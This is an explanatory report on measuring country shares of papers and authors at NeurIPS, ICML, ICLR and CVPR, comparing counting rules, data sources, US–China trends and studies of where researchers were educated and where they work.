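# Country shares of papers and authors at the leading machine-learning conferences

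## How is a paper assigned to a country, and why do counts of the same conference disagree?

A country's share of conference papers is the percentage of a conference's papers credited to researchers in that country. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at annual conferences rather than in journals, so analysts who want to know which country leads in AI research often count the papers at a few conferences, usually NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR. Their results can differ even on which country came first at one conference in one year. Each author on a paper lists one or more workplaces (affiliations), and the analyst has to match these to countries and decide how much of the paper to credit to each country.

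### The four conferences

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and draws contributors from the widest range of fields of the four, from statistical physics to psychology. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers all of machine learning and applications such as computational biology, speech recognition and robotics. ICML (2026) reported 6,552 accepted papers from 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, focuses on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition,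 covers images and video. CVPR (2026) accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions, or about 25%.

These rates also depend on which submissions are counted. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR submissions, and the organisers rejected another 779 on procedural or content grounds. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision.

Acceptance counts as a mark of quality because specialists read every paper and reject most of them. For ICLR 2026, about 18,000 reviewers wrote more than 76,000 reviews. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, treats NeurIPS authors as the field's elite. CVPR also points to its proceedings' second place in Google's 2025 Scholar Metrics, which ranks publications by how often other researchers cite them. But NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the chairs there concede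 that growth on this scale makes reviewing noisier, since they have to recruit less experienced reviewers. This noise matters more for the fate of a single paper than for a country's share of five thousand, unless it happens to favour one country.

### What goes into the total

Published totals for NeurIPS 2025 range from 5,275 to 5,823 papers. The lower figure comes from the *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, and is close to the official count of 5,290 for the main track. The higher figure, from Carnegie, almost certainly also includes that year's two other tracks, one for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and one for position papers, which argue for a point of view. A tally by root, a contributor to the CSPaper forum, lists 40 accepted position papers and 1,995 submissions to the datasets track.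 Subtracting the official main-track count and the position papers from Carnegie's total leaves 493 papers, about 25% of the datasets submissions. That is close to the track's 25.3% acceptance rate a year earlier, as reported in NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

The choice of which papers to count matters more as conferences add new categories. CVPR 2026 introduced a "Findings" track for solid papers ranked just below the main programme. In *The Map of CVPR 2026*, genawass counted 941 of them, and including them enlarges the conference by nearly a quarter. NeurIPS (2026) has invited presentations of 88 journal articles at its December meeting. An analyst who downloads everything at the conference will include work that the conference never reviewed.

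Counts also differ in whether they measure papers, authors or institutions. A paper with twelve authors at one university counts as one paper, twelve authors or one institution. Paper Copilot counts author entries, so a person with three papers is counted three times. For NeurIPS 2025, it finds 12,046 entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. Carnegie also counts authors, but sorts them both by where they work and by where they earned their undergraduate degree.

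### Dividing the credit

Most papers have authors at more than one institution, so the analyst needs a rule for assigning them to countries. *Scaling Phenomena in the Growth Dynamics of Scientific Output* gives the example of a publication from four institutions, two in the United States, one in the Netherlands and one in Belgium. Fractional counting splits one credit equally among the institutions, so the United States gets half and the other two countries get a quarter each. Whole counting gives a full credit to either each country or each institution involved. The United States gets one credit if the analyst counts countries, but two if the analyst counts institutions and then adds them up by country. First-author counting assigns the paper to the country where its first-named author works.

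Let N be the number of accepted papers, n(p) the number of institutions on paper p, and n(p,c) the number of those in country c. The sums run over all papers.

| Rule | Credit of country c | Share of country c |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, by country | W(c) = number of papers with n(p,c) ≥ 1 | W(c) / N |
| Whole, by institution | U(c) = Σ n(p,c) | U(c) / Σ n(p) |
| Fractional | F(c) = Σ n(p,c) / n(p) | F(c) / N |
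| First-author | A(c) = number of papers whose first author works in c | A(c) / N |

Under the first rule, a joint paper counts once for each country listed on it, so the shares can add up to far more than 100%. Under the other three rules, the shares add up to 100%.

Four hypothetical papers show how the counting method can change which country ranks first. The first paper has a Chinese first author, four Chinese institutions and one American institution. The second also has a Chinese first author, with one Chinese and one American institution. The third has an American first author and the fourth a British one, and each has one American and one British institution.

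| Rule | China | United States | Britain | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, by country | 2 | 4 | 2 | United States |
| Whole, by institution | 5 | 4 | 2 | China |
| Fractional | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | United States |
| First-author | 2 | 1 | 1 | China |

The United States contributed to every paper, so it leads when we count how many papers each country took part in. Counting by institution puts China ahead, because one paper lists four Chinese institutions. Fractional counting limits that paper to one credit in total, which returns the lead to the United States.

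Specialists in measuring science have argued about these rules for decades. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports the view that whole counting measures participation and fractional counting measures something else. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), a league table of universities, offers both but prefers fractional counting for comparisons, because whole counting counts a joint publication several times. The usual complaint against fractional counting is that equal shares misstate who did what, since the laboratory that ran the experiments gets as much credit as the one that commented on a draft. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) replies that whole counting also gives all co-authors the same weight. First-author counting is meant to reflect who did the work, which by convention is mostly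 the first author, but it gives the other co-authors no credit. A similar method credits only the country of the corresponding author, who handles correspondence about the paper. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) describes this method as fractional counting with a zero for every other country.

The fractional rule is the best fit for statements of the form "country X produced so much of this conference". Whole counting by institution, used in the best-known ICLR chart of 2026, is the hardest to interpret because a country gets more credit for a paper when more of its own institutions share it.

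### ICLR 2026 under three rules

Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a Ukrainian computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, made that chart from a dataset of 5,356 accepted papers. Ling reported in the South China Morning Post article *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* that, among the top 50 institutions, mainland China had about 44%, the United States about 32%, and Hong Kong, counted separately, 7.7%. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first with 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

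Lopushanskyy compiled two other rankings, which The Star included in its reprint of the article. Tsinghua still led the ranking by first author, but with 174 papers, since nearly half of the papers listing Tsinghua had a first author from another institution. Chinese universities also held the next three places. In the fractional ranking, mainland China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

The counting rule may not explain the whole difference between a 12-point Chinese lead and a tie, because the set of institutions changed too. The article gives the first pair of figures as shares of the top 50 institutions and the second pair as shares of the total.

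Separating them requires a whole count over all institutions, and the website AI World has something close to one. Its *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) puts Chinese institutions at about 40% of the affiliations on posters, the ordinary form of presentation, and American ones at about 30%. SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* gives what appear to be the underlying numbers: 5,000 for China, 3,785 for the United States, 1,594 for Europe and 2,192 for everyone else. SuanNi calls these papers, but they add up to 12,571, more than twice the number of papers at the conference, so they must be institution credits. China's share is 39.8% and the United States' is 30.1%. This dataset is different from Lopushanskyy's, but the two agree closely on Tsinghua, with 331 papers in one and 332 in the other.

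AI World's Chinese total seems to include Hong Kong, which complicates the comparison. Data Party THU's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* lists the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology among the Chinese institutions in the same data. In the top 50, Hong Kong held about 15% of the combined Chinese credit. Its share of the full list is probably smaller, because Hong Kong has only a handful of universities while the mainland has many lesser ones. That puts the mainland's share between 33.9% and 39.8%.

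| Count of ICLR 2026 | Mainland China | United States | Mainland lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, top 50 institutions (Lopushanskyy) | 44% | 32% | 12 |
| Whole, all institutions (from SuanNi's figures) | 33.9% to 39.8% | 30.1% | 3.8 to 9.7 |
| Fractional (Lopushanskyy) | 28.1% | 28.3% | −0.2 |

On these figures, the wider base accounts for 2 to 8 points of the 12-point swing, and the rule for 4 to 10. An even split is a fair guess, and the data don't support a more precise one. The fractional result is also odd because it leaves 43.6% of all credit for the rest of the world, including Hong Kong, whereas the whole count leaves 30%, excluding Hong Kong. Perhaps papers from smaller countries list fewer institutions, or some institutions in the dataset have no country attached. In the second case, the Chinese and American shares are both too low, though they could still be nearly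 tied.

Splitting the credit lowers China's figure more than the American one, most likely because Chinese papers list more institutions, many of them domestic. Companies hold about a quarter of China's credits in SuanNi's figures, and a paper by a Chinese university, a state laboratory and Alibaba counts three times for China under the whole rule and once under the fractional one. For science as a whole, however, *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) found that switching to fractions lowered the American figure more than the Chinese one. That study gave each country at most one credit per paper, so only international collaboration could inflate its whole counts. A correction factor taken from one kind of whole count will therefore give misleading results when applied to the other.

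### From the name on the paper to a country

All of this assumes that the analyst knows where each author works. Analysts can find this in the affiliations printed under a paper's title or on OpenReview, the website that NeurIPS and ICLR use for submissions and reviews. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) requires every author to have an OpenReview profile. Profiles are easy for a program to read, but authors keep the same one across conferences and update it when they change jobs, so it can stop matching the affiliations on their papers. For NeurIPS 2026, authors submitted in May and will present in December. If a doctoral student in Shanghai wrote a paper in the spring and joined a company in California in the autumn, an analyst who reads the student's current job in December will credit the paper to the United States. These errors shift credit towards the countries researchers are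 moving to, so they do not cancel out.

Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) used OpenReview for AI World's count of NeurIPS 2025. For ICLR 2026, AI World switched to the affiliations in the papers and called this the more robust approach. It probably is, but any difference between the two counts now combines the effect of the new method with any real change in countries' shares.

Taking affiliations from the papers themselves also introduces errors. Paper Copilot does this for ICLR 2026, and its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* shows 11,395 author entries for China and 5,251 for the United States, a ratio of more than two to one. The same site's ratio for NeurIPS 2025 was 1.3 to one. The two conferences accepted about the same number of papers a few months apart, so it is hard to believe that American authorship fell by 42% in between while Chinese authorship fell by 5%. The eight largest countries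 together have about 6,200 fewer entries at ICLR, which looks more like missing data than a real decline.

Companies raise a different problem, since a multinational has laboratories in several countries and a headquarters in one. The standard example is Microsoft Research Asia, whose main site is in Beijing. Analysts can credit its papers to China, based on location, or to the United States, based on the parent company. AI World treats Microsoft as an American institution. Microsoft's web page for *Integer-Centric Neural Video Compression* lists the company's other ICLR 2026 papers by author and title but not by laboratory, so sorting them by location means opening each one. The choice makes a modest difference, at least for Microsoft. Data Party THU counts 222 American and 158 Chinese orals, the small group of papers that the conference selects for talks. It credits Microsoft with 15 of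 the American orals, and moving all of them to China would narrow the gap from 64 to 34.

Hong Kong matters more. Lopushanskyy lists it separately, as AI World did for NeurIPS 2025, but AI World apparently counted it as part of China for ICLR 2026. Paper Copilot, which follows United Nations names for countries, seems to do the same. Two Hong Kong universities have 869 author entries between them at ICLR 2026, more than all of Singapore, yet Hong Kong does not appear in the site's list of the largest countries. Hong Kong's 7.7% and the mainland's 44% add up to over half of the credits of the top 50 institutions, which some social-media users mistook for over half of all the papers at ICLR. The near-tie in the fractional count is for the mainland alone, and any Hong Kong share above 0.2 percentage points would put China as a whole in front.

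Finally, some authors have two employers. Suppose a paper has two authors, one with posts at both Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, the other at Stanford. An analyst who splits the credit by institution gives each country a third. One who splits it equally between the authors, then between each author's institutions, gives the United States a half, and China and Singapore a quarter each. Whole counting gives all three countries a full credit. Under first-author counting, if the author with two posts comes first, the analyst has to choose between China and Singapore. Many use whichever affiliation the author listed first.

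## How have the US, Chinese and other shares of accepted papers changed?

In 2020 the United States led NeurIPS by so much that the choice of counting rule could hardly change the ranking. By 2025 China was ahead on most counts, but the choice of rule could now affect the ranking. No single count covers the whole period, so tracing the change means comparing several counts made with different methods.

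### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2025

The best starting point is *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which studied a short-lived rule requiring NeurIPS authors to write about the social effects of their work. The study recorded the affiliations on all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and used whole counting, so a paper with affiliations in several countries counted once for each. The United States appeared on 1,229 papers (65%) and China on 295 (16%), followed by Britain with 12% and Canada and France with 6% each.

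They also report how many papers came from one country alone: 795 for the United States and 97 for China. Under first-author or fractional counting, a country gets full credit for papers that came from it alone and none for papers it had no part in. The American share in 2020 was therefore between 42% and 65% under either rule, and the Chinese share between 5% and 16%, so the United States was well ahead whichever rule is used. Two-thirds of the papers with a Chinese affiliation also listed an institution in another country, compared with about a third of the American ones, so Chinese work at NeurIPS in 2020 depended heavily on foreign partners.

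Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, give a lower Chinese share of 13.6% for 2020, and 17.5% for 2021. They took the first figure from an analysis by S. Ivanov and the second from the news site Synced. They don't give the counting rule for either, so part of the increase may come from a change of method. They think both figures are too low because multinational companies were counted as American wherever their authors worked.

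Paper Copilot used the same method to count author entries, not papers, for NeurIPS 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its *NeurIPS 2023 Venue Overview* lists 5,834 entries for the United States and 3,633 for China. In its *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview*, the two countries are two entries apart, and in 2025 China was ahead by a third. The table gives these figures and the site's author-entry counts for ICML and CVPR.

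| Conference | China | United States | Chinese entries per American entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 3,633 | 5,834 | 0.62 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 6,954 | 6,952 | 1.00 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 12,046 | 9,058 | 1.33 |
| ICML 2024 | 3,106 | 4,639 | 0.67 |
| ICML 2025 | 5,521 | 5,920 | 0.93 |
| CVPR 2022 | 5,683 | 3,222 | 1.76 |
| CVPR 2023 | 6,234 | 2,947 | 2.12 |
| CVPR 2024 | 7,145 | 3,271 | 2.18 |
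| CVPR 2025 | 8,192 | 2,966 | 2.76 |

The overviews list only the eight largest countries, so they give ratios between countries but not shares of the whole conference. Paper Copilot also warns that its country charts can leave out authors whose affiliation is missing or ambiguous. The ratios are reliable as long as these omissions affect both countries in a ratio about equally.

Between 2023 and 2025, American author entries at NeurIPS grew by 55%, nearly as fast as the number of accepted papers, which grew by 64%. Chinese entries more than tripled. The eight largest countries together had 3.8 entries per paper in 2023 and 5.0 in 2025, which suggests that author lists grew longer, and most of the additional authors were in China.

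The date at which China drew level depends on whether Hong Kong is included. Paper Copilot seems to count it as part of China. If so, the mainland alone was still behind in 2024, but it probably led by itself in 2025. China's margin that year was 2,988 entries. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, the only institution from the city among the top eight, had 439, and Hong Kong would need about seven universities with that many entries to account for the margin.

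### Two leaders at NeurIPS 2025

The Economist counted NeurIPS 2025 papers by first author and credited 2,152 to China and 1,810 to the United States, a Chinese lead of 19%. China's lead in author entries is larger, at 33%, perhaps because papers led from China have more authors.

AI World's *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) compared all accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 and also found that China had become the largest contributor, with faster growth than any other region. It gave no country totals with this finding. The companion article, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (2025), describes the data as each paper's unique affiliations, which amounts to whole counting by institution.

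The United States is ahead in one secondhand count, with about 2,450 papers to China's 2,370. The count is attributed to Paper Copilot, but the site's overview of the conference shows only author entries by country, so this count deserves less weight than the other counts. It could still be correct, and if it is a whole count by country, it fits well with The Economist's result. Subtracting the first-author papers from the whole counts leaves about 640 papers that the United States contributed to without supplying the first author, and about 220 for China. The United States would then have contributed to slightly more papers, while China supplied the first author on more. The subtraction assumes that both counts cover the same set of papers, which may be only roughly true.

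No country count of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2026 seems to have appeared yet, but one should come soon. AI World published its 2025 results during that year's conference, and the 2026 meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with further meetings in Atlanta and Paris later that week.

### CVPR: an earlier rise in computer vision

China's rise came earlier in computer vision than in general machine learning. Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2022 Venue Overview* shows 76% more author entries for China than for the United States. At NeurIPS 2023, the United States still had 61% more entries than China. Even in 2025, China's lead at NeurIPS was smaller than its 2022 lead at CVPR.

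Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2023 Venue Overview* lists 2,947 American entries, its *CVPR 2024 Venue Overview* lists 3,271, and its *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 2,966. American entries thus rose by less than 1% from 2023 to 2025, while the number of accepted papers grew by 22% and Chinese entries by 31%. China pulled away at CVPR largely because American participation barely grew, whereas American participation at NeurIPS was still growing when China overtook the US.

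These figures begin after China had taken the lead, so they don't show when that happened. An older analysis, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI's *2020年人工智能几个重点领域顶级国际学术会议分析报告* (2021), gives some indication. It covers ten leading AI conferences of 2020, including all four discussed here, and draws on AMiner, a database of researchers and their publications. Its best-known figure is that 53.2% of CVPR authors were ethnic Chinese, the highest proportion at any of the ten conferences, compared with an average of 26%.

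The 53.2% includes ethnic Chinese researchers at American, Singaporean and other foreign institutions, so China's share by affiliation was very likely lower, and the United States may still have been ahead. In the same analysis, half of the ten authors with the most papers at the leading vision conferences, CVPR and its European counterpart ECCV, worked at Chinese institutions. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three institutions with the most papers were Google, MIT and Stanford. This is consistent with an earlier Chinese rise in vision, though ten prolific people are weak evidence about thousands of authors.

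Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI also looked at the best-paper awards, which went to 13 papers across the ten conferences. By their count, 35 of the 51 authors worked in the United States and about five in China. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology and colleagues at Cambridge wrote the only winning paper from a Chinese institution, which received its award at ICML.

AMiner would be a natural source for a longer series by affiliation, but its coverage is incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues looked up NeurIPS authors from 2012 to 2021 and the authors they cited, they found an institution for only 61%. They expected the gaps to bias the results towards China, since AMiner is Chinese and probably has better data on Chinese researchers.

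### ICML and ICLR

Comparable ICML data cover only two years. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* shows the United States with about 50% more author entries than China, and its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* shows the margin down to 7%. On this measure, the United States led ICML in the same year it lost the lead at NeurIPS.

Timing explains some of the difference, since ICML meets in July and NeurIPS in December. In date order, the five meetings had 0.62, 0.67, 1.00, 0.93 and 1.33 Chinese entries for each American one. The ratio fell only at ICML 2025. If the trend continued, China led ICML in 2026, but no count by the same method was found for that meeting or for CVPR 2026.

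ICLR has no comparable series. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* has 18,906 entries for China and 18,875 for the United States, but it seems to count everyone who submitted a paper, including those whose work was rejected. The eight countries with the most entries have 47,053 between them. That would be nearly 13 authors per accepted paper from those countries alone, given 3,703 accepted papers, but about four per paper across all 11,672 submissions, which is much more likely. The site's 2026 total is far smaller, so comparing the two years would show a sharp drop in authorship that did not happen.

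In *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, Sallan (2026) counted published papers using records from the Scopus publication database. Under whole counting by country, the United States came first, China second, and Britain and Canada next. But Scopus held only 504 papers from the conference, about 14% of those accepted, and there is no indication that they are a random sample. This is weak evidence that the United States still led in 2025. For 2026, China is well ahead under whole counting by institution, while mainland China is level with the United States under fractional counting. China may therefore have moved up, but the data don't show how far.

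The organisers don't supply the missing data. ICLR publishes country figures for participants, and in 2026 the United States had the most, with 2,375, followed by China with 1,804. But participants include people without a paper, and their numbers depend on visas, travel costs and the conference's location.

### The selective conferences and the whole field

China passed the United States in conference papers in 2019, according to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI. That comparison covered AI conferences of every kind, including many far less selective than NeurIPS, so it can't serve as an early point in a series for the four conferences. In 2020, the United States still had four times as many NeurIPS papers as China by the whole count of Ashurst and colleagues. China took the lead in total conference papers about five years before it drew level at NeurIPS.

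### Other countries

South Korea has made the largest gain at NeurIPS of any country behind the US and China. It overtook Britain in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's author entries.

| Author entries at NeurIPS | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 481 | 580 | 1,120 | 133% |
| Britain | 665 | 943 | 1,044 | 57% |
| Germany | 454 | 550 | 924 | 104% |
| Singapore | 356 | 512 | 777 | 118% |
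| Canada | 407 | 476 | 743 | 83% |

The Economist's first-author count for 2025 has the same order, with 244 papers for South Korea, 230 for Britain, 210 for Germany and 157 for Singapore. The ranking is more credible because two very different counting rules produce it. In 2020, under whole counting, Canada had 110 papers and South Korea 59. By 2025 South Korea had 1.5 times as many author entries as Canada, and a difference in rules is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. South Korea did well earlier in computer vision, ranking third at CVPR every year from 2022 to 2025.

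Praas and colleagues write that countries beyond China, the United States and Europe are rapidly closing the gap, and name Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Japan. Paper Copilot's figures for South Korea, Singapore and Canada support this relative to the United States, since all three grew faster than it did. However, Singapore and Canada lost ground to China. South Korea is a partial exception, because its entries grew by 93% between 2024 and 2025, while China's grew by 73%.

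Europe's share is harder to track because no figure after 2020 uses the same counting rule. In 2020, 29% of NeurIPS papers had at least one European affiliation. For NeurIPS 2024, ELLIS (2024), a European network of machine-learning researchers, lists 606 papers by its members. Of these, 532 were in the main track, about 13% of its total, but the network leaves out many European researchers. At ICLR 2026, European institutions had 12.7% of the institution credits in SuanNi's figures, but this measure differs too much from the 2020 one to show a fall from 29%.

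### Leading institutions

Google had the most papers at NeurIPS 2020, with 240, followed by Stanford with 141. Tsinghua was seventh with 74, and Peking University had 38. In Paper Copilot's author entries, Google still led in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Tsinghua was first with 859, followed by Peking University with 607 and Google with 550. The top eight included five American institutions in 2023, but only Google in 2025.

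Tsinghua also came first in AI World's data for 2025, but Google was second, ahead of Peking University, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. AI World counts an institution once per paper, while Paper Copilot counts every author, so Peking University probably had more authors per paper than Google.

Rankings of institutions can also hide a country's strength. At CVPR 2022, Google ranked first with 316 author entries to Tsinghua's 314, although China as a whole had far more entries than the United States. Chinese vision research was spread across many universities and companies. By 2025, Peking University, Zhejiang University and Tsinghua were the top three at CVPR, and Meta was the only American institution in the top eight. ICML has changed more slowly, and Google still led Tsinghua there in 2025 by 543 entries to 473.

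The Chinese institutions with the most accepted papers are mostly universities. Data Party THU lists five Chinese institutions at the top of ICLR 2026, all of them universities except the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. Shanghai Jiao Tong University had 240 papers, second to Tsinghua. According to SuanNi, Alibaba had the most papers of any Chinese company, with 137, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had 124.

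## Where do the authors come from, and where do they work?

When papers are counted by affiliation, a Stanford paper is counted as American even if all its authors studied in Beijing before moving to California. Tracking those moves means tracing each author's career, which takes far longer than reading affiliations off a paper. Most of the evidence on NeurIPS authors' careers comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker and two studies of the 2025 conference that built on it.

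### How the tracker works

MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, first sampled authors by surname. For *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), its researchers listed 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames at NeurIPS 2018, looked up 69 of them at random, and estimated that about a quarter of all 3,824 authors came from China. For NeurIPS 2019, Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee instead took a random sample of papers and looked up the people who wrote them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that this sample contained 675 authors. The conference had about 5,000 authors, according to *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), and 1,428 papers, so the sample probably covered a little under 200 papers.

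Sheehan and Banerjee recorded where each author took an undergraduate degree, went to graduate school and worked at the time. They treated the country of the undergraduate degree as the author's origin. They counted doctoral students as working at their university, so a Stanford doctoral student who took an undergraduate degree in Nanjing has a Chinese origin and an American workplace.

Papers don't list nationality or birthplace, and the country of an author's first degree is an imperfect substitute because it misplaces anyone who left home before university. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so she counts as American. A Vietnamese student at Tsinghua would count as Chinese. MacroPolo thought that, on balance, this method slightly understated the Chinese share in its 2018 figures. It also distorts migration figures. If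 a student from Shanghai goes to Berkeley at 18 and later takes a job in Beijing, the tracker shows an American moving to China.

### Three editions

The second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered NeurIPS 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment produced a third edition in September 2026, which covers NeurIPS 2025. It includes far more people, 10,280 according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese report on an article by Ma. MacroPolo's former archive address now hosts a "Version 3.0" of the tracker, MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. Its figures, such as 11% retention in China, are incompatible with all three editions and should not be taken for MacroPolo's.

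| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin share, China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Work share, China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work share, United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Retention rate, China | 34% to 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 retention rate has two values because MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that 34% of Chinese-origin authors were physically in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang reported that 37% were at Chinese institutions. Both figures come from the same sample of about 180 people, and the sample size alone gives a margin of error of at least 7 points.

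China's work share nearly quadrupled because China educated a larger share of the authors and kept a larger share of those it educated. The two changes contributed about equally. If retention had stayed at 37%, the growth in origin share would have lifted the work share to about 21%. If the origin share had stayed at 29%, the rise in retention would have lifted the work share to about 20%.

### Why China keeps more people and still loses more than it gains

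Carnegie reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Both figures come from comparing where each author took a first degree with where that author works now, so they don't measure movement in 2025 alone. Someone who left China in 1995 counts the same as someone who left last year.

Let O be the number of authors who took their first degree in a country, W the number who work there, and S the number who did both. Then O − S people left, W − S people arrived, and the net flow is

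(W − S) − (O − S) = W − O.

A country's net flow divided by the sample size equals its work share minus its origin share, because the people who stayed are counted in both shares and cancel out. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives 2025 work shares of 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States. Subtracting origin shares of 57% and 13% and multiplying by the sample size of 10,280 gives net flows of −1,686 and +2,179. These differ from the published flows by no more than rounding the origin shares would produce.

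The same figures, together with the retention rates of 69% for China and 89% for the United States, give approximate numbers for each group.

| Authors in the 2025 sample, to the nearest ten | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there | 5,900 | 1,370 |
| Of these, still there | 4,070 | 1,220 |
| Of these, now elsewhere | 1,830 | 150 |
| Came from another country | 100 | 2,300 |
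| Work there now | 4,170 | 3,520 |

China's 100 arrivals could be from about 70 to 130 because the retention rate is rounded, but even 130 is few. China would have to retain about 98% of its graduates for so few arrivals to make up for those who leave, well above the American rate of 89%. Some of the 100 are probably Chinese nationals returning with a foreign first degree. Carnegie finds one American-origin author in China for every 30 Chinese-origin authors in the United States, compared with one for every 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has tried to attract more foreigners over the past two years with a visa for scientists and generous grants.

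China's net loss has hardly changed as a share of all authors, at 18% in 2019, about 19% in 2022 and 17% in 2025. Chinese graduates are now roughly twice as likely to stay in China, but they also make up twice as large a share of authors.

### A second sample of the same conference

The Economist also applied MacroPolo's method to NeurIPS 2025, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

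| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Origin share, China | 57% | 51% |
| Origin share, United States | 13% | 12% |
| Work share, China | 41% | 37% |
| Work share, United States | 34% | 32% |
| Retention rate, China | 69% | 68% |

Both studies put China ahead, and they nearly agree on retention. They differ by 6 percentage points on the share of authors who come from China, a large gap for two studies of the same conference. Chance might explain the gap if the estimates would vary enough from one random sample to another.

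The usual formula treats every author as a separate draw. But co-authors often share an employer, so seven authors of one Tsinghua paper carry much less information than seven authors picked from across the conference. For a share p in a sample of n authors, with an average of m authors per paper, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ].

Here ρ measures how alike co-authors are in the country they come from or work in. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if all of a paper's authors share a country. None of the studies reports ρ, so the 0.5 used below is an assumption. The average m is about 3.5 for 2019, 6.7 for The Economist's sample and 4.4 for Carnegie's.

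| Estimate | Margin if authors were independent | Margin if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Chinese origin, 29% | ±3.4 points | ±5.1 points |
| 2019, working in the United States, 59% | ±3.7 | ±5.6 |
| The Economist, Chinese origin, 51% | ±1.5 | ±3.0 |
| The Economist, working in China, 37% | ±1.5 | ±2.9 |
| Carnegie, working in China, 41% | ±0.9 | ±1.6 |

Each study sampled a sizeable part of the conference, which makes these margins somewhat too wide, but papers also vary in their number of authors, which makes them somewhat too narrow. The Carnegie row is also calculated as if its papers were a random sample, which they may not have been.

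The large shifts since 2019 are far outside any of these margins. The 18-point rise in the Chinese origin share between 2019 and 2022 is too, even if MacroPolo's second sample was no bigger than its first. China's lead over the United States in 2025 is less certain in The Economist's figures, because the lead is 5 points and the margin on the difference is also about 5 points if ρ is 0.5. In Carnegie's figures, the lead is 6.4 points, which would be well outside the margin of 2 to 3 points. China was very probably ahead, since both studies show it leading.

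Chance doesn't explain the 6-point gap in origin. Its combined margin is 3.4 points, and stays below 5 even if ρ is 1, the most extreme assumption. The gap in China's work share is 3.6 points, with a combined margin of 3.3, so chance could account for most of it.

### Who got into the sample

The gap in origin more likely comes from how the authors were chosen. MacroPolo's earlier samples were random. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that for 2025, Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors "with full career histories", using AI coding tools to process researchers' OpenReview entries and people to check the results. This 40% therefore seems to consist of authors whose histories were complete, not a random sample. Doctoral students are more likely than senior professors to list an undergraduate degree, and China's researchers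 are younger. The Economist cites figures from the data firm Digital Science in which 47% of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. Selecting on complete histories could easily raise the Chinese share.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Carnegie's American shares are higher than The Economist's too. The Economist's Chinese and American shares, by both origin and workplace, are all between 89% and 94% of Carnegie's. The ratio of Chinese to American authors is therefore almost the same in both studies, about 4.3 by origin and 1.2 by workplace, and the studies differ mostly in the share of authors they assign to the rest of the world. The Economist may have kept people with missing information in its total, which would lower every country's share by a similar proportion. Its tally of papers by first author includes a "not available" category, but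 it is a guess that its author sample did the same.

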